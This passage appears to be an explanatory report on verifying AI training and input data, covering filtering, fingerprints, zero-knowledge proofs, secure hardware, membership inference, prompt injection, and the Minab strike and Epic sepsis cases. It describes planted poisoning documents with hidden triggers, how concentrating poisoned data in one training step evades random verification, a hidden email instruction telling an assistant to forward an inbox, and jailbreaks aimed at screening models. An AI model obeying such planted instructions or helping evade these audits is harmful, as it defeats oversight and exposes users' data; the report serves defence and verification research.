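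In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering by training several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. Their strictest filter rejected any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. In a milder version, a small model reviewed the documents rejected from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, reducing the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

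The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Most earlier safeguards for open models had failed within several hundred steps.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool, because filtering had not removed their general ability to read and apply a text. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It helped against supplied facts, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied facts in the prompt.

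A data check could have confirmed that the documents were gone, and a test without supplied documents would have shown that the model lacked the knowledge. Both results would have been correct, but neither would have shown what the model could do with a search engine. Testers therefore need to give a filtered model the tools and information that a real attacker would have. The experiment was limited to small models, and its main test used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, so it did not measure whether anyone could build a weapon.

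Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model, retained much of its hacking ability after filtering. It scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%.

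Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score would have risen 57.5 points from the previous model without filtering, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. The new model was still much better at hacking than the previous one, though someone who verified only that Moonshot had deleted the hacking material might have expected it to be worse.

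The likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer can leave out much of the literature on dangerous biology without making a model worse at most tasks, but removing everything useful for hacking would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming. The comparison also doesn't show how much hacking ability further training would restore, which O'Brien and colleagues measured for biology.

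### Which check answers which question

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue in *Auditing AI* that access to the finished model lets an auditor determine unambiguously how it behaves under different conditions. This is true of the conditions the auditor tries. The auditor can use the data to find others to try, such as a trigger phrase, or to work out why a result is misleading.

| Question | What a test of the model can establish | What a check of the data can establish |
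|---|---|---|
| Can the model carry out a dangerous task? | Yes, if it succeeds; failure leaves doubt | Only that relevant material was present or absent |
| Will its safeguards stop an attack? | Yes, for the kinds of attack tested | Very little |
| Does a secret trigger change its behaviour? | Only if testers find the trigger | Sometimes, if an inspector recognises the planted material |
| Did it learn from the test questions? | Seldom with confidence | Yes for exact copies, less reliably for reworded ones |
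| Did it acquire a trait from another model? | Sometimes, under the right test conditions | Rarely from the content, but provenance shows which model to examine |
| Did narrow training cause wider misbehaviour? | Yes, if the tests cover other subjects | At most, that there is a reason to test |
| Did the developer remove dangerous material? | Only indirectly, from gaps in the model's knowledge | Yes, if the inspector has the data actually used |
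| Can it use dangerous facts supplied by a user? | Yes, if testers supply similar facts | No |
| Did the developer have permission to use the data? | No | Yes, with records of licences and consent |

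## How a claim about training data can be verified

A developer might make three claims about the data behind a model:

- We used this dataset.
- We used nothing else.
- We left out a certain kind of material, such as instructions for making biological weapons.

Positive evidence can support a claim that a developer used a particular dataset. For example, a model that reproduces long passages from an obscure book almost certainly learned from a copy of it. To show that the developer used nothing else, a checker needs a record of the whole training run, because other data could have entered at any unrecorded step.

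Proving that some material was left out is just as hard, because a clean dataset is weak evidence if the developer also trained on another one. The checker also has to search the whole dataset and decide what counts as a match. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can keep a text's sensitive content without matching the original wording. A developer could delete every copy of a weapons manual and still train on a summary of it.

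### Fixing the data with a fingerprint

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If a developer publishes a dataset's fingerprint before training, it cannot later substitute another dataset without causing a detectable mismatch. Cryptographers call the published fingerprint a commitment.

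A developer can build a tree of fingerprints by fingerprinting each document, then repeatedly combining the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. To prove that a document belongs to a set of a billion, the developer reveals only that document and about 30 fingerprints, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed storing the details of a training run in such a tree and signing the final fingerprint.

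Fingerprinting a dataset takes far less computation than training on it, and the method works for datasets of any size. But a commitment to a fingerprint proves only that the developer had the dataset at a certain time and has not changed it since, so a verifier also needs evidence from the training run that the model was trained on that dataset.

### Replaying parts of the run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed an early method for connecting a model to its data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore use three partial checks:

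1. The verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint on the declared data and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't be identical, because hardware introduces small random differences.
2. The developer derives the random starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset's fingerprint. Changing any document changes both, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that appears to lead to the same model.
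3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the data just before it unusually well. Models briefly remember what they have just seen, and a fake checkpoint lacks this effect.

The method was tested on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Excluding any retraining, the checks used 1.3% as much computing power as the original training run.

The method is much better at showing that the developer used the declared data than at showing that it used nothing else. The memory test cannot find undeclared text because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Retraining revealed an undeclared 5% addition to the data, but only in the segment that contained it, so a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect hidden triggers or copyright violations. It also doesn't cover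 reinforcement learning, and it requires the verifier to see the developer's data and weights.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) fingerprints the data and the weights at every training step, links the records in a chain, and repeats a random 1% of the steps. The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters and was trained on two graphics processors. The system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It reliably detected when the researchers had added, removed or replaced data, but they had spread these changes evenly across the run.

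A developer that concentrated its cheating would be harder to catch. If it cheats in *k* steps and each step has a 1% chance of being repeated, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.99^*k*.

If a verifier repeats a random 1% of training steps, the chance of including at least one poisoned step is about 92% when the poisoned documents are spread over 250 steps, but only 1% when they are all in one step. The 250 documents in the poisoning study, about 420,000 tokens, would have fitted into one step of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which processed 491,520 tokens per step. The trigger might not work as well if the model were trained on all the documents at once, but a verifier who wanted to rule out poisoning in a single step would have to repeat nearly every step.

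How much a verifier can prove from the record also depends on what the developer discloses. A verifier who has the data and the training details can check for both additions and omissions. If the developer shares only the finished weights and the record, the verifier can still check that a particular text, such as a test question, was not in the training data. This would help testers judge whether a model's score comes from having memorized the test.

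The fast version of the system relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption about a company with skilled engineers and a reason to cheat. Their largest model is also about 500 times smaller than Kimi K2, an older open-weight model with roughly a trillion parameters.

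### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its private inputs. For example, the developer could prove that a training step began with the committed weights, used documents from the committed dataset and produced the next set of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a system for fine-tuning, in which the verifier never sees the documents. The proof fails if the developer substitutes a document that the agreed rules do not allow.

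Anyone can check a proof in seconds or less, but making one is slow. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the developer has to express the computation as algebra on whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid much of the cost by leaving the training process out of the proof. The two papers give these times:

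| What the proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| One step of LoRA fine-tuning | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| The finished model's score on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | A language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

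The LoRA proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step it verifies. At four minutes per proof, proving 10,000 steps would take about four weeks on one processor, even though LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. These systems are far from able to prove the full pretraining of a frontier model.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score without showing the weights. The method tests a finished model securely, but it does not establish which data produced the weights, even though the paper's full title calls it a "proof of training".

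*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training generally do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the procedure is part of what the verifier checks.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that random checks could reduce the computation such proofs require enough to make them practical for frontier models. Under their plan, the developer would publish fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and the model's design before training, and more fingerprints during training. A device controlled by the auditor would record traffic between the developer's machines, making it harder to fabricate a training run. The auditor would then pick training steps at random, and the developer would repeat them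 and prove that the results matched the record.

The same system could check some claims about the data's content. A public classifier would examine documents drawn at random from the committed dataset, and the developer would prove that the classifier flagged less than an agreed share of them.

The plan would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but nobody has built it and it hasn't been shown to work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept to take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems, including how to cover reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token.

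### Attested secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, and sign a statement identifying the software they loaded. This is called attestation. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so an outsider can confirm which program is running without trusting the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that extends this protection to graphics processors and encrypts the links between them.

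A developer could use such hardware to run an approved training program that fingerprints every batch of data and signs the record. The record would show that the run used the declared data and nothing else. The verifier would not need proofs of every calculation but would have to trust the hardware.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, puts the loss of speed on protected graphics processors at under 5%. Older systems protect only the central processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) finds that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. The paper's approach keeps the records and random checks in the protected processor and sends the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics processors. Frontier companies have used protected processors more for testing, as with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, than for training.

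Secure hardware has had flaws that let researchers extract secrets by measuring how a processor behaves and cause errors by disrupting its operation. A few companies also control the designs, which is a problem if the verifier is a government that doesn't trust those companies or their home country. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built verification chips could take six to ten years to reach regulators.

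Attestation also covers only the machines that have it. A developer could train a model elsewhere on undeclared data, then use its weights as the starting point for training on the attested machines.

### Inferring the data from the model

Authors and publishers who suspect that a developer used their work often have access only to the finished model. They can try a membership inference test, which uses the model's behaviour to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text from elsewhere, but the difference is often too small to be useful.

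*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) evaluates one of the strongest tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, under unusually good conditions. The researchers trained more than 4,000 language models, with up to a billion parameters, on different random selections from the same collection, so they could compare how models behaved when trained with and without each text.

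Researchers evaluated a test for whether a text was in a model's training data. They measured how often it ranked a text from the training data above one that was not in it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For models trained once through an amount of data suited to their size, the test never reached 70%, and for the largest model it was right about 55% of the time. Repetition made texts easier to detect. When the researchers trained a small model twice on half the data, the rate rose from 62% to 74%.

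Each test used 128 comparison models. An author in a real dispute cannot train even one comparison model at frontier scale, so they have to use weaker methods.

Even a test that usually gives the right answer may not be good evidence that a model was trained on a particular text. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that an accuser has to show that the test rarely flags text the model was not trained on. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the disputed text, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out.

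Some researchers estimate a test's false-alarm rate with texts written after the model's training ended. But newer texts mention different people and events, so the test may only be distinguishing old text from new. Unpublished drafts are a better comparison but still unreliable, because once an article is published, other websites may quote or discuss it, and the model may have learned from those sites instead of the article.

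Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative in which a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. A model that was not trained on the article has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of giving that number a higher probability than each of the other 999,999,999 possibilities. Publishers can also put a hidden statistical pattern in their text. If they have done neither, they can still try to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word.

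All these methods can provide evidence that a developer trained a model on a text, but they cannot prove that it did not, because training on a text does not always leave a detectable trace. They are therefore more useful for supporting an accusation than for refuting one.

### How many documents an auditor must read

An auditor with access to the data can look for dangerous material directly, but nobody can read a frontier dataset. Suppose that *k* of its *N* documents are dangerous and the auditor reads *n* at random. The chance of finding at least one is

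1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*.

A Chinese standard sets a sample size of 4,000 for manual checks. If 250 of a billion documents are planted, a sample that size has about a 0.1% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 12 million documents, which would take one person about a hundred years of full-time work at one minute per document. In the invented set of ten million medical posts, the same sample size would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 250 posts about the drug dose, and a 95% chance would require about 120,000 posts.

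Random sampling is good at finding common problems. If 1% of the documents contained personal information, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, however large the dataset. Sampling can therefore support a claim that a type of content makes up less than a certain share of the data, but it is a poor way to show that the content is absent.

Targeted search is better when the auditor knows what to look for. Software can find every exact copy of a known trigger phrase or test question. It can also group nearly identical documents, which would probably reveal the 250 medical posts even if the auditor had never heard of the drug. An attacker could make this harder by wording each document differently.

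Automated screening can help when no list of phrases would be enough. Suppose a classifier reads all billion documents and flags 80% of the 250 planted ones, along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags about a million documents, of which 200 are planted. To have a 95% chance of finding a planted document, the auditor needs to read about 15,000 of the flagged documents, instead of 12 million from the full dataset.

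This works only if the 80% figure also holds for the attacker's documents. A classifier tested on crude examples may miss careful ones, and then reading more of the flagged documents won't help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using trusted AI models to search large amounts of data for violations, but warns that AI systems handling sensitive data would need to resist jailbreaks better. Jailbreaks are a risk here because a planted document could contain instructions aimed at the model screening it.

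Nobody can fully check a developer's claim that it removed all dangerous material. It would be more realistic to verify that a particular filter examined every document in the committed dataset, and to publish how often that filter misses dangerous material in tests.

### Inspecting data without taking it away

Auditors can inspect data without receiving a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing some material to a few members of the audit team at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement, although they will still remember what they see. An article in Lawfare about a possible agreement between the United States and China argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors, because both sides can read an inspection program in advance and confirm that it reports only what they agreed to.

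In 2024 AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial of the kind of enclave test later used on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each side supplied a mock version of its secret material, so a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real files. The whole process took 28 minutes, including just over a minute to transfer the files and run the test. The trial used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the Gemini tests, by contrast, protected material that was actually secret.

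A data audit could work in much the same way. The developer would load its dataset, and the auditor would load a list of search terms hidden from the developer. But the enclave would only guarantee that the approved program searched the files it received, and the developer could load a cleaned copy. The program should therefore fingerprint the files first and compare the result with the commitment made before training. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes checking random samples of previously committed records on computers with no outside connection.

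The results can also reveal secrets. An auditor needs to read suspicious documents to judge them, and even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot about a dataset if the auditor asks enough questions. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how many questions the auditor may ask and who may read the documents the program flags.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify claims about training data. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data or the model and receive answers with proofs, without seeing either. This would remove the need to trust a hardware manufacturer, but proving the training still takes the most computation.

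### Synthetic, purchased and inherited data

When one model writes training data for another, a fingerprint of the data can confirm that the text has not changed, but not which model wrote it. To check the source, a verifier would have to regenerate a sample using the first model with the same prompts and randomness settings. This check matters because a model can pass on traits through text that looks harmless. The verifier may also want to know what data the first model was trained on.

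In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to all of it beforehand. A system like Liu and Sharma's might fingerprint each batch as the model generates it, but they demonstrated theirs on ordinary pretraining.

A developer that buys data from a vendor can prove what it received but not how the vendor obtained it. The vendor could publish a fingerprint of the dataset when it sells it, and a verifier could compare that with the developer's fingerprint. A match would show that the developer had not changed the data, but not that the people described in the data had agreed to its use, or that experts had written the answers the vendor sold as human work. Checking those claims would require the vendor to keep its own records and undergo a separate audit.

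A model built on an earlier one inherits whatever the earlier model learned. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could exploit this by training on private data first and approved data afterwards. If the developer presents the half-trained model as the starting point, every later step can pass inspection. Choi and colleagues prevent this by requiring random starting weights, but a company that legitimately adapts someone else's model cannot meet that requirement.

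A company that builds on a published model can prove which model it started from by comparing fingerprints of the weights. Questions about that model's training data then go to its original developer. If the developer published no fingerprint of its data before training, a fingerprint made later cannot prove which data the developer had at the time, and every model built on the original has the same gap in its record.

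## Data that reaches a model after release

Input data is everything that people and programs give a model in use, including the user's prompt, the product's standing instructions, earlier parts of the conversation, retrieved documents, database records, images and results from software tools. It affects the model's answers without changing the model's weights. Even a perfect record of the model's training would not show this data.

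Text from a conversation can later become training data if the developer keeps it and trains on it. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to protect such data as carefully as any other training data, and to validate the model again each time they add some.

### Why input needs separate checks

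Most input data does not exist yet when government testers examine a model. Much of it belongs to the deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use) or to third parties such as patients and website owners, and the developer may have no right to see it. Input data also changes daily, so a deployed system can get worse while every statement about its training data and test results remains true.

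The NSA guidance calls a change in the general character of the input "data drift". For example, a supplier might switch a measurement from miles to kilometres, or a merger might change which files staff normally open, so that security software wrongly flags their work as an attack. The guidance treats slow changes as probable drift and abrupt ones as probable attacks. This is a rough guide, because a change of units is abrupt without being an attack, and an attacker could change the data slowly.

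A model's input can bypass precautions the developer took in training. For example, models trained on filtered data still used dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt.

### False, hostile and unauthorised input

Some input is false or out of date. A model that reads an old address correctly will still send a letter to the wrong house, even though nobody intended harm.

In prompt injection, someone places instructions in a model's input to steer it. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and has to infer from context which parts to obey. A user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's emails, and one email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The attacker may get the whole inbox if the assistant can send email, but can at most distort the summary if the assistant can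 only write summaries.

Data poisoning changes the weights, so its effects can last as long as the model does. Prompt injection requires no access to the training data and works as soon as the model reads the malicious instructions. An attacker can also steer a model without giving it instructions, by altering a fact in the data it reads, such as a supplier's bank account number.

The deployer may also have no right to use the input. A clinic might let an assistant search the files of patients who never agreed to it, or a lawyer might paste a client's confidential contract into a public chatbot. The answers could be accurate and harmless, so testing them would not reveal the problem. Someone has to check the input against the relevant consents, contracts and access rights. The NSA guidance recommends sorting data by sensitivity and restricting access accordingly. It also says that a system's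 output should generally have the same classification as its input, since a summary of a secret file can be secret too.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

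The evidence that outdated data contributed is fairly strong. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation. Officers at US Central Command had taken the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which labelled the school a military target. The building was once part of the neighbouring naval base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

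Other parts of the military apparently had better information. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases also carried warnings about severely outdated intelligence on Iranian targets, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings in a rush to provide targets.

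A UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account in September. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. But the mission also concluded that American forces had recklessly failed to update and verify their intelligence, and it found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

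The role of AI in the deadly strike on a school in Iran is in dispute. American planners used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence. Anthropic's model Claude worked with it to identify points of interest. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view.

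In September, however, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that heavy dependence on AI was one of the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. This reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school.

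The March and September accounts may both be right. If officers checked less because they thought the software was checking, AI contributed to the strike even though it worked as Palantir intended. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed*, blames the data alone and argues that a person consulting the same database would have made the same mistake. That is true of someone who looked only at that entry, but a person with time to look at recent images or heed the warnings might have found the error. The military used Maven partly to save time, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one target record in 1,000 were wrong, a list of that length would contain about one error on average.

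The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing its report on the Iran school strike. As of mid-October, officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### The Epic sepsis model

People can also blame input data for a fault in the model. The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's electronic health record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted its first version, a statistical formula much simpler than a frontier model.

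Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a version of this model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model had a 63% chance of scoring a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not, compared with 50% for guessing. Santoro notes that it missed about two-thirds of the cases and attributes this to hospital staff entering laboratory results and vital signs late or in fields that the model could not read.

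Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, gave a different explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified past sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

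Later research supports Singh. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients that measured the model's accuracy at different points in their stay:

| Predictions included | How often the model ranked a sepsis patient higher |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
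| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The model seems to have relied on signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis, such as tests and treatments. This is partly a problem with the input data, but complete and tidy records would not have solved it, because the most useful entries did not exist until a clinician had acted. The weakness was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results from several hospital systems and found 65% overall, though the results differed greatly between systems.

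The strongest evidence against Santoro's explanation comes from the second version of Epic's sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92%, and the old one between 65% and 84%. Evidently, a better model could predict sepsis more accurately from the same hospitals' records. Some of the improvement may have come from adapting the new version to each site's past data, including the gaps in that data.

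Missing data still limited when the new sepsis model's scores could be used. Epic recommended ignoring them in a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the study, depending on the site.

The main fault in the first version therefore probably lay in how Epic chose its training data and defined what the model should predict. Epic could correct those choices, but the hospitals could not. A hospital that followed Santoro's diagnosis might have improved its record-keeping but kept the old model, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

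### What signatures and fingerprints can establish

Different people can check different things about input data:

| Check | Who can do it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record of where a file came from | Anyone who receives the file | Whether the content is true or current |
| Fingerprint of a document or database | The deployer, or an auditor with access | Whether the content was right to begin with |
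| Comparison with an independent source | The deployer or the data's supplier | Errors that both sources share |
| Review of consents, contracts and access rights | The deployer, an auditor or a regulator | Whether the data is accurate |
| Log of what the model received | The deployer, or an investigator with access | Why the model responded as it did |

Content credentials, one kind of signed record, attach cryptographically protected information about origin and edits to a photograph or other file. According to the NSA guidance, they do not establish whether the content is true. An authentic satellite photograph of Minab from 2012, for example, would still have been misleading about the site in 2026.

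For databases, the guidance recommends a log of changes that people can add to but not delete from. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and digital fingerprints reveal unauthorised changes in storage or in transit. These measures would help a bank discover that someone had altered an account number, but they would not have exposed the Minab error, which arose because nobody had updated the entry. An expiry date might have worked better, because the system would have refused to use the old entry until someone confirmed it against recent images.

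Retrieval from the internet is harder to protect. Some training datasets are lists of links to web pages, and the guidance warns that an attacker can buy expired web addresses on such a list and replace their content. Buying enough of them to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. The same attack could work on an assistant that looks up pages from a stored list. A fingerprint would reveal the substitution on a page that should stay the same, but it can't distinguish an attack from a normal update to a news page or price list.

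None of these checks stops prompt injection by itself. A supplier's correctly signed document can contain a hostile instruction if the supplier is dishonest or has copied text from someone who is. Deployers can reduce the harm by limiting what an agent may do, for instance by requiring a person to approve payments and messages to new recipients.

### Reconstructing what the model received

After a failure, investigators need to know what data the model received. The NSA guidance recommends logging the path that data takes through an AI system. For a language model, a useful log would contain the model version, the standing instructions, the retrieved text, the tool results and the answer, each with its time. It also needs a copy of each database record, or a way to recover the version the model received. A record's number alone is not enough, because someone may correct the record before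 an investigator looks it up.

In the 2024 sepsis study, researchers could separate predictions made before a blood culture from those made afterwards because the hospital had kept the model's scores from ordinary care, along with their times. Without the times, they would have had only the flattering figure of 87%.

For the Minab strike, a complete log could show whether Maven presented the school as a target, whether a warning about old data appeared on the screen, and whether anyone opened the warning. But someone outside the chain of command would have to be allowed to read the log. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual detailed intelligence review of the strike. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

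Logs also create risks, since they collect patients' records, confidential messages and trade secrets in one place. A deployer has to decide how long to keep the logs and who may search them.

### What testers can learn before release

Testers cannot inspect the data a model will receive after release, but they can measure how it handles bad input. To test for prompt injection, they give an agent an ordinary task, plant instructions in the emails or web pages it will read, and count how often it obeys them. They should also count how often it completes the real task, because an agent could avoid instructions planted in emails by refusing to read email at all, which would make it useless.

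CAISI's attack on the released version of ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. The attack also relied on flaws in the surrounding software, so its success rate reflects the security of the whole product, not just the model's resistance to hostile text.

A model that rarely obeys planted instructions can still pose a serious risk when an attacker can try many times. If it obeys one in 1,000, an attacker who sends 5,000 independent messages has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

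Testers could examine how a system handles false or outdated input in the same way, by giving it two conflicting records or a ten-year-old one and seeing whether it warns the user. They would also have to count false alarms, because staff who receive many may start to ignore warnings. When the first sepsis model raised an alert, the patient had only a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to Hindustan Times. Testing those tools with deliberately outdated records would show whether they work.

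A test of how easily a model is misled is most informative when run on the deployer's own system, with its databases, permissions and staff. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* objects to concentrating oversight on frontier models in a laboratory, and cites CAISI's own view that monitoring after deployment is crucial. A government review can show a hospital or an army how easily a model is misled, but they still have to check whether their own records are true.

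## The European Union and China: rules that cover both model and data

American and British testers depend on developers' cooperation and mostly examine models without their training data. The European Union and China have rules for both models and their training data. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the dangers and document the training data. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can investigate these developers. China requires companies to check samples of their training data and test their models' answers before they offer a generative AI service to the public.

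### Which models face extra duties in the EU

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing these models.

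The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in the proposed US Risk Evaluation Act, so it covers more models. It is also easier to change, because the Commission can update it on its own.

Two law firms reproduce the duties in Article 55 of the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers must:

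- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack

The Act leaves the evaluation to the developer, so a government tester may never see the model. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It would therefore do little to regulate a model that an American company used only in its own US offices, even if that model were more capable than anything on sale in Europe.

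### The report on the model

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes its overarching aim as improving the EU's internal market and encouraging the use of trustworthy AI. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

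Developers that sign the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says developers must repeat the Code's risk process before a significant update. This partly closes the gap left when a developer changes a model after a review.

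The AI Office therefore learns about a model before the public can use it, but only from the developer. The Act does not make the developer wait for the office to approve the report, so the requirement is a compulsory notification, not a licence.

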